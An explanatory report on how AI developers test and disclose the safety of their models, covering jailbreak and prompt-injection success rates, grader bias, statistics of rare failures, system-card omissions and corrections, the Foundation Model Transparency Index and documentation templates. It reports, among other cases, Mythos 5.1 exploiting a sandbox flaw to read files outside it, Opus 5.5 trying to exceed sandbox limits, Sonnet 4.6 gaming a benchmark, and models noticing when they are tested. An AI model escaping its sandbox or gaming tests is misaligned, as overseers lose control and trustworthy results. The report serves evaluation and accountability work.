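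Sometimes a developer does not test a version. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each answer, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking strong proxies. In its cards, OpenAI also compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so the older models' figures may differ from those it published at launch.

### How hard the testers push

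Elicitation can raise a model's score for dangerous ability, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it gave models larger token budgets. A developer has to decide how much of this work to do for each model. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated tests of chemical and biological ability and skipped the tests with human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Skipping them saves a great deal of money on a small model but leaves weaker evidence, since an expert working with the model might draw out abilities that an automated test misses.

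A higher effort setting does not always give a higher score. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 first stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at the "max" effort setting. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "high", a lower setting. A tester who used only "max", assuming it was best, would have underestimated the model.

Testers of a model's defences put their effort into the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, and 58% of its attempts on coding tasks succeeded against Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in coding or computer use. The improvement is large, but an attacker trained on older models may be better at exploiting their weaknesses than the new model's. In one OpenAI jailbreak test, the attackers could read Astra's replies and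 change their approach over several messages, which makes a good score harder to get than on a fixed list of prompts.

### Who marks the answers

When one Claude model grades another's answers on political topics, Anthropic has trained both. The grader may approve of an evasive answer because it would have written the same one, or miss a factual error that it shares. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic states in the hub's entry for Mythos 5.1 that the model under test also judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw.

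A shared bias matters less when a company compares its own models. If the grader inflates the scores of Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 equally, the difference between them stays roughly right. The same bias would distort a comparison with a model from OpenAI or Google, whose style the grader may score lower.

Even a small error rate in the grader matters when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the grader misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It would report a failure rate of about 2.8%, and most of the reported failures would be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but still missed a fifth of the unsafe answers, it would report 0.8%.

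Developers can check a grader's judgments against people's. OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers, then had people independently judge the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may be true, since checking claims is tedious, but OpenAI itself decided who was right. For its open-ended questions, it used o3 as the grader even though o3 was also one of the models being compared. It published the grading prompts, so outsiders can at least see what it asked the grader to do.

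### What a perfect score shows

After marking the answers, the developer turns the marks into a percentage. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections, both on the API and on claude.ai. The harmful requests included ones to spread false information about how to vote.

A model with a small failure rate can still get a perfect score. If it fails on each request with probability p, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. For p = 0.5%, this is 22%, so such a model could easily have passed. For p = 1%, it is about 5%. Statisticians conventionally reject any failure rate that would give the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is just under 1%.

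The "rule of three" gives the same answer without a calculator. After n trials with no failures, the upper bound is about 3/n, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The rule works because solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

For a ministry that expected 10,000 harmful election requests, the result is therefore compatible with anything from no failures to about 100. This range assumes that the ministry's requests resemble the test requests. Anthropic based its 300 requests on patterns it sees in real use, so a new kind of trick could succeed much more often. Running the same requests on the API and claude.ai doesn't amount to 600 independent trials, because a request that is easy to recognise on one is probably easy to recognise on the other.

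Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user tried to wear the model down. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of them on the API and 98% on claude.ai. Anthropic does not say in the text how many conversations it ran. With 100 in each setting, the gap would be one failure against two, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be 100 against 200, and the ministry should ask why the model did worse on claude.ai, where Anthropic's own instructions are in place.

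### Two successes against five

The hub's Fable 5.1 entry includes a test in which Gray Swan's attacker tries to hijack a model that is operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five times against Opus 5 (0.18%). A careless writer could use those percentages to call Fable 5.1 more than twice as secure.

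If every attempt were independent, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.01% to 0.26% for Fable 5.1 and from 0.06% to 0.42% for Opus 5, so the intervals overlap for much of their length. If the two models were equally secure, seven successes would still split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45% of the time. Anthropic describes the models as comparable and says the difference "is not distinguishable from noise".

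The real uncertainty is greater because the attempts are not independent. All 200 attempts in a scenario involve the same task and the same opportunities for attack, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 3, and 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 940 independent ones.

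A hospital would care most about a scenario that Anthropic did not test. The attacker succeeded at least once in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 43%. The test shows that a single attempt rarely works, but 14 scenarios are too few to show how many kinds of task are vulnerable.

The larger differences in this test are much more convincing. The attacker succeeded in 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5 (70 successes) and 2.25% against Sonnet 5 (63 successes). Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07% both with and without its additional safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards help, but with only two successes without them, there was little room for improvement.

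### One attempt or fifteen

Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's testing centre created another test of prompt injection. Anthropic reports that the chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, and was 1.0% for Opus 5.5.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 7.1% for k = 15 gives p of about 0.49%. The same formula then gives a figure for any other number of attempts:

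| Attempts (k) | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculated) | 11% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 10 (calculated) | 70% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 15 (published) | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 (calculated) | Almost 100% | 39% | 6.5% |

The headline figure for the same Haiku 5.5 model could be 0.5% or 39%, depending on k, the number of attempts an attacker gets. The right k depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who hides an instruction on a single web page may get one attempt, while someone who can keep emailing a hospital's assistant may get hundreds.

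The calculated rows are only approximations because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen. In the extreme case, if 7.1% of scenarios always fell to the first attempt and the rest never fell, the success rate would be 7.1% for one attempt, for 15 and for 100. Such variation makes the formula's estimate too low for a single attempt and too high for 100. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, since later attempts become more likely to work. Anthropic avoids some of the problem by including measured rates for one and 10 attempts in a chart, and a buyer should use those instead of the calculated ones.

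OpenAI instead averages its results per query. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in the company's own test of hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. The remaining 0.21% success rate per query would become about 3% over 15 independent attempts. OpenAI's 99.79% and Anthropic's 7.1% aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one attempt and the second covers 15, and the two companies used different attacks.

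### What goes into the system card

Developers leave some results out of system cards. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage from the Haiku 4.5 card in which Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of one test. The test put the model in extreme situations designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real case. Publishing a flattering score would have been worse, but readers still had to accept Anthropic's judgment about a result they could not see.

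The cards do report many bad results. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, its faster GPT-5 model, did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, both by statistically significant margins. It attributed three other declines to noise. A company could misuse that explanation by applying it only to bad results, but OpenAI also described one of gpt-5-thinking's gains in the same card as not statistically significant.

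Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, to read files outside it. The incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity, appears in the card's executive summary but not in the hub's entry for either model.

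### What the hub leaves in the card

The hub's summaries of the three Claude 5.5 models cover different subjects, so the text has few figures that a buyer can compare directly. The table below combines the hub with what is known from the cards for Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5:

| Test | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness, API | 97.9% | No figure in hub text | Card: slightly better than Opus 5 |
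| Elections | No figure in hub text | All 300 harmful requests handled safely | Card: slightly below Opus 5, within the margin of error |
| Harmless responses on disordered eating, API | No figure in hub text | Card: weaknesses remain | 95.64% |
| Refused harmful coding requests | 85.2% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful computer tasks | 79.5% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Hijacked within 15 attempts | No figure in hub text | 7.1% | 1.0% |
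| Tried to cross a sandbox boundary | No figure in hub text | No figure in hub text | 1.5% |

Only two rows have figures for all three models, and Anthropic gives both sets of figures in the Haiku 5.5 entry. A buyer who opened only the Opus 5.5 entry would miss them. Charts in some entries add results for other Claude models, but only on the subjects Anthropic chose for each entry.

Even the two complete rows need careful interpretation. The coding test has 61 harmful requests, each run 10 times. The repeats measure how consistently a model handles each request but don't add new kinds of request, so a gap of three or four points between models may depend on just a few of the 61. In the computer test, the gap between Haiku 5.5 and the other two is equivalent to three or four of the 112 tasks.

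The omissions matter most where the card is less favourable than the hub. The hub's Fable 5.1 entry says Anthropic's automated audit found the model "somewhat more honest" than earlier ones. It leaves out the card's finding that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say something false when it judged the harm to be low. The card also reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5.

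The Opus 5.5 entry has a similar gap. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, highlights the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated audit. In the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated and did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The hub's Opus 5.5 entry omits both findings, although the 81.0% in the later Haiku entry reflects the first. For Haiku 5.5, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found remaining weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advised developers who use the API to add their own safeguards. A hospital would need that advice more than the information about elections in the Haiku entry.

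But the hub also includes unflattering results. Anthropic chose to summarise disordered eating for Opus 5.5 even though the model scored slightly below Opus 5 on the API, 95.64% against 96.89%. In the same entry, Anthropic discloses that Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to comment on users' bodies when they shared a picture, for example on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. In the sandbox test, another Claude model invented situations to tempt Opus 5.5 past its limits. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to exceed them in 1.5% of cases, all of which Anthropic considered low severity. In the Fable 5.1 entry, Anthropic says the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping.

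The full cards cover many of the subjects that the transparency pages leave out. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card has separate sections for elections, political even-handedness, disordered eating, harmful coding and computer use. Another recent Claude card has the same headings, so a buyer can expect to find most of these subjects in any recent card. Finding them takes patience, because the Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's cards can be much shorter, and in *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

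The cards are less helpful for comparing scores. Anthropic often describes a new model's results relative to its predecessor, so the hospital may learn that Opus 5.5 is slightly below Opus 5 on elections without learning how it compares with Haiku 5.5. Tests also change between cards. Anthropic introduced a new set of long election conversations alongside Opus 5 in July 2026, so scores from before and after that date may measure different things under the same heading. A common reporting template would make such changes easier to spot.

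### Corrections after release

A developer can change how it presents a result after publishing it. OpenAI released the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and made its first listed changes on September 9. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which helps readers judge whether the model could have learned to pass them. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In a section on how often Astra reasons about the way it will be graded, OpenAI rewrote the explanation and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". OpenAI listed no corrected scores that day, but its edits changed what readers could conclude from the existing scores.

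On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, its test of how models handle health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. A hospital that consulted the card in the first 19 days would have read the wrong values on the test closest to its work. OpenAI gives the reason for the correction in the log but not its size or direction, so the hospital would need a copy of the old card to find out whether the error mattered. On the same day, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so the card contains two sets of results.

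Anthropic gave more detail when it corrected the Sonnet 4.6 card in March 2026. An improved check for cheating had found nine more cases in which the model solved problems in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic marked those answers as wrong and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It did not rerun the test, and it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. The log gives the old score, the new score and the method, so a buyer can see that the change was too small to affect a purchase.

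## How outsiders measure what developers disclose

A ministry comparing several developers has no time to read every system card in full. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have done part of this reading, using a fixed checklist called the Foundation Model Transparency Index. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini. They published editions in 2023, 2024 and December 2025, and the December edition is still the latest on the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

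### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

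The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report answering every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers used public documents to write reports for six more that they considered too significant to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. They also had an AI agent, built on Claude 4, search for the same information. For the average company, the agent found something extra on 13 indicators and missed something on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check what it found.

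Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and have no score. xAI did not send a report either, but the researchers scored it anyway, and it tied for last. A company without a score may therefore be no more open than the lowest-scoring companies.

Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, making 1,300 decisions in all. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31. A company that did not respond could therefore end up with a much lower score.

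### One point earned and one lost

Under indicator 51, a developer earns a point for disclosing the parties it has contracted to evaluate a model's risks. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the point in its report on Claude 4, which lists the names Anthropic had published, including Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research, Deloitte and the British and American government institutes.

Indicator 50 covers outside organisations that evaluated the model before release. Anthropic had named many of these organisations, but it scored zero because it had not disclosed the terms of their work. To earn the point, a company normally has to state who controls publication of the findings and whether either side paid the other. In the researchers' sample answer, METR decides whether to publish, must first show its results to the developer, and receives no payment. The hospital would learn more from an answer like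 that than from a list of names, because it could judge how independent the test was.

However, Anthropic could also have earned the point by stating that nobody outside the company had evaluated Claude 4 before release. That is reasonable in an index of disclosure, since reporting that there were no outside evaluations fully answers the question. But a company with no outside testing can then outscore one with several outside testers, so buyers should not read the total score as a safety rating.

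Small differences in wording can decide a point. Anthropic lost one point after writing that it used several methods to clean its training data, "including deduplication and classification", partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. It earned a point on another indicator with a single sentence saying that it develops Claude models independently and does not derive them from other frontier models. The report cites no document in support. The researchers recorded Anthropic's statement but did not test whether it was true.

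### The December 2025 scores

The mean score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
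| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 |

Most of these developers have since released newer models. A hospital considering Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use Anthropic's score of 46 as a sign of how the company behaved in 2025, but the score doesn't apply to the model the hospital wants to buy.

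Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for disclosing how much people use their models and for what, 26% for computing power, and 29% for impact, which includes who the users are, but 69% for their acceptable use policies. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's.

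Companies gave reasons for some of these gaps. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic repeated one sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so a company can disclose this information. IBM may have had less to lose, since its $10 million model was small. Developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

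The findings on testing matter more to a buyer. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM's risk tests were reproducible. Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

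Anthropic objected that publishing some risk tests could spread dangerous information and let the questions leak into training data. Both are good reasons to keep a test private, but they don't explain why Anthropic left its answer blank on train-test overlap, the share of a test's questions that the model had already seen in training. None of the 13 companies earned the point for train-test overlap.

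Overlap between test questions and training data can easily change which model looks best. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 9% of a test. It would score 63.6% (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.60) and could beat a rival that had seen none of the questions but could answer 62% of them. A buyer who knew the size of the overlap could correct for it.

### How far to trust the index

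Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. The 17-point fall in the mean overstates the decline because the researchers did not score the same companies in both years. Four companies were new in 2025, and they averaged only 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the mean fell 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Among these nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost an average of about 14.

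The indicators changed too. Only nine stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from earlier ones. Some became harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A company could therefore lose points even if it still disclosed everything it had before.

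Some companies did disclose less, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Neither company gave that information in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the change in the mean.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. One explanation is that companies can include unpublished facts unavailable to outsiders. Another is that secretive companies don't volunteer to write reports. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. On these, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally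 much smaller, which suggests that writing the report accounts for a good part of the overall difference, although six indicators are too few to show how much.

Anthropic's score of 46 is probably a little low for this reason, though the company responded at length to its draft scores. IBM's score of 95 is based largely on answers IBM wrote, which nobody has audited.

Every indicator also counts equally. A company gets one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for explaining how it keeps and deletes users' data, though the hospital would care far more about the second. Anthropic missed the second point because it left unclear how a deletion request affects the training data for current and future models. OpenAI earned it, despite a total score 11 points lower. A buyer should pick out the dozen or so indicators that matter to it and read those answers, which the researchers publish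 in full.

The results also suggest that customers can influence disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and wants evidence before it buys.

### Late and missing system cards

A complete system card is little help to someone who had to choose a model three weeks before the card was published. Only two of the index's indicators cover timing, by checking whether companies published their ability and risk tests at release. The index also scores only one model per company. OpenAI earned the point for risk tests with o3, so its failure to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, released the same month, did not affect its score.

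Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 with no model card. On April 2 the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Fortune, 2025). It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay (Fortune, 2025).

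For weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all or whether it had dangerous abilities, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The article was responding to people who defended Google by saying that the White House commitments did not require a report on the day of release. People using the preview had to wait even longer for full details. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and the next one would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

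OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and did not plan to write one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report excerpted by AllSides (2025), that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A month later OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Such a weakness can matter even in a model that is not at the frontier. For example, a hospital that built a patient-facing tool on GPT-4.1 in April would have wanted to see the StrongReject score first.

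Both companies have published cards regularly since then. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares the cards of 28 models, covers nine from OpenAI, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for the main Gemini models from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. However, Google gives only one date for each card, which may be the date of its latest update. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card is now dated June 27, 2025, so readers cannot tell from the list when it first appeared. Nor can they tell whether Google's newer cards came out on time.

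xAI has a more uneven record. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. It later published one, which xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) mentions. That card, from November 2025, covers the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

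The date on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is April 7, 2026. If AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* is right that developers got access on March 10, they waited four weeks for it. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, a report on a small trade site, says that Grok 4.5 also launched without a card, in July 2026. (xAI has used the name SpaceXAI since SpaceX bought it.)

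A card for Grok 4.5 now exists, but SpaceXAI says its "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists sections on jailbreaks, child safety, weapons, self-harm and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users). In *Trust & Safety*, xAI says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, but it doesn't say when. A buyer who needs the results before signing a contract should ask for a date.

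The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It counted only specific safety results for a named model, not general claims that a company had tested or trained a model for safety. It found such results for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had them by launch.

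The index also found little disclosure about risk from the two Chinese companies it covers. DeepSeek earned one of the five available points and Alibaba none. But SemiAnalysis counted every release equally, so a minor variant of an old model lowers the percentage as much as a new flagship does. Some companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so readers cannot use its count to judge whether Google, OpenAI or xAI publishes more promptly than its Chinese competitors.

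## What standardised documentation adds

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index had to set its own 100 questions because AI companies do not all answer the same ones. Standardised documentation would set the same questions for every developer in advance.

A standard document has fixed fields, defined terms, a required level of detail, a record of its versions and an owner other than the developer. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has all five. Anthropic's hub gives only the month of a model's release, while the form has separate date fields for the model's first release through any channel and its arrival on the EU market. Developers report the amount of training data as a number and state the unit, such as tokens or images. Every copy of the form has a version number and the date of its last update. Because Anthropic doesn't own the form, it can't remove fields the way it removed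 rows from its hub.

### The first templates

Researchers proposed three influential documentation templates in 2018 and 2019. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a template for models, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues) introduced one for documenting datasets, and a team at IBM created FactSheets.

| Template | Subject | Fields |
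|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations |
| Datasheet | A dataset | Motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| FactSheet | An AI service | Purpose, performance, safety, security, origins of the data and models |

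Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of patient summaries overall, and a tenth of the summaries are for patients who don't speak the hospital's main language. The error rate could be 11% for those patients and 1% for everyone else.

IBM modelled its FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole service, which may combine several models, so its scope comes closest to what a hospital buys.

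Developers were free to ignore all three templates, and many did. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study that found cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### One subject, 97 headings

Developers who write model cards often choose their own headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. After using software to group similar names, it counted 97 headings for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licences.

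A ministry that wrote a program to collect every "Intended use" section would therefore miss many sections about usage. Some of the 97 headings may cover different things, though, because "usage" can mean either how to run a model or what it is for.

The Hugging Face cards also covered technical subjects more completely than safety. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces an answer.

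Mamirov and colleagues then built a template of their own, with a weight for each section:

| Section | Weight | Some of the items in it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Jailbreaks 4, hallucinations 4, red-teaming results 1 |
| Critical risk | 20% | Cyber risk 5, child safety 4, privacy 2 |
| Model details | 15% | Architecture 4, version 2 |
| Model data | 15% | Training dataset 7, data processing 6 |
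| Intended use | 10% | Primary uses 5, unsuitable uses 3 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Inputs 2, outputs 2 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware 2, energy use 1 |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Risk mitigation 4 |

These weights reflect the researchers' priorities. A hospital would probably care more about privacy than architecture, but architecture counts for twice as much here.

To score a model, a program searches the web for evidence on each item. Three language models then independently label the evidence "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decides the label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The 50 models lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200 (74%).

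The low cost makes it easy to repeat the exercise, but the scores need careful interpretation. If each of the three language models mislabels 10% of items and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but voting doesn't help when all three misread a vague paragraph in the same way. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, which would have shown how often this happens. An item marked "absent" may also be in a document that the search missed. The paper's text describes 23 subsections while its table of weights lists 36, so readers can't be sure what the program scored.

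xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each reached about 80%. Yet xAI tied for last in Stanford's index with 14 out of 100. The two projects asked different questions and did not score the same set of models, so both results could be right. A company that advertised only the 80% would still give buyers a misleading impression.

### Four official templates

Governments and standards bodies have since taken up the work:

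| Document | Owner | Who receives it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | EU Code of Practice | EU and national authorities, companies that build on the model | In use by companies that signed this part of the code |
| Summary of training content | European Commission | The public | Compulsory, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Two international standards bodies | Whoever the developer chooses | Published in 2025, voluntary |
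| NIST AI 300-1 | NIST, a US government standards agency | The public | Draft, voluntary |

The Model Documentation Form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the form lets a developer gather in one place the information the Act requires. Not every developer uses it. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the code's safety chapter but not its transparency chapter. The law firm Latham & Watkins says open-source models are generally exempt unless they pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for the dangers of the most powerful models.

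The form has three audiences. Developers must proactively give some items to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. The AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission, receives its items only on request and must state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The level of detail depends on the recipient:

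| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not given |
| Computing power for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not given |
| Length of training | Days | One of four bands | Not given |
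| Intended uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |
| How to integrate the model | Not given | Not given | About 100 words |

A hospital that builds its own summarising tool on Claude could count as a downstream provider, but one that buys a finished product would have to ask the product's maker. The form has no field for safety test results, which the code covers in its safety chapter.

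Developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of each model's training content on their own websites and wherever they publicly distribute the model, by the time it enters the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) is six pages long and has three parts. The first identifies the developer, the model, and the types and amount of training data. The second covers the sources of the data. In the third, developers explain how they respect website owners' objections to data mining and how they remove illegal content.

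The template also has a line for the version number, with links to earlier versions. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that line reads "Version #1", with an update date of July 23, 2026. Readers can therefore tell which text was current on a given day, which they can't do for a single entry on Anthropic's hub. The summary also names the responsible company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited.

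ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy that gives companies and their customers a shared vocabulary for information about an AI system, its models and its data. They can use it to work out what to disclose. Two companies could follow it and still publish very different amounts of detail.

The newest template is in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July 2026. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to submit the final text to the American committee that contributes to international AI standards. If that committee proposes the text and the international group accepts it, the usual negotiations will follow. NIST does not expect to maintain the document itself.

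The draft's basic model template has eight fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identification is compulsory, so a developer could conform by publishing little more than a model's name and version.

However, the draft would help with the problem of the 97 headings. It would require developers to put any published information that matches a field, or a reference to it, in that field, and to keep irrelevant material out. A company could still keep its test results secret, but it couldn't publish them under a heading it made up and claim to follow the standard.

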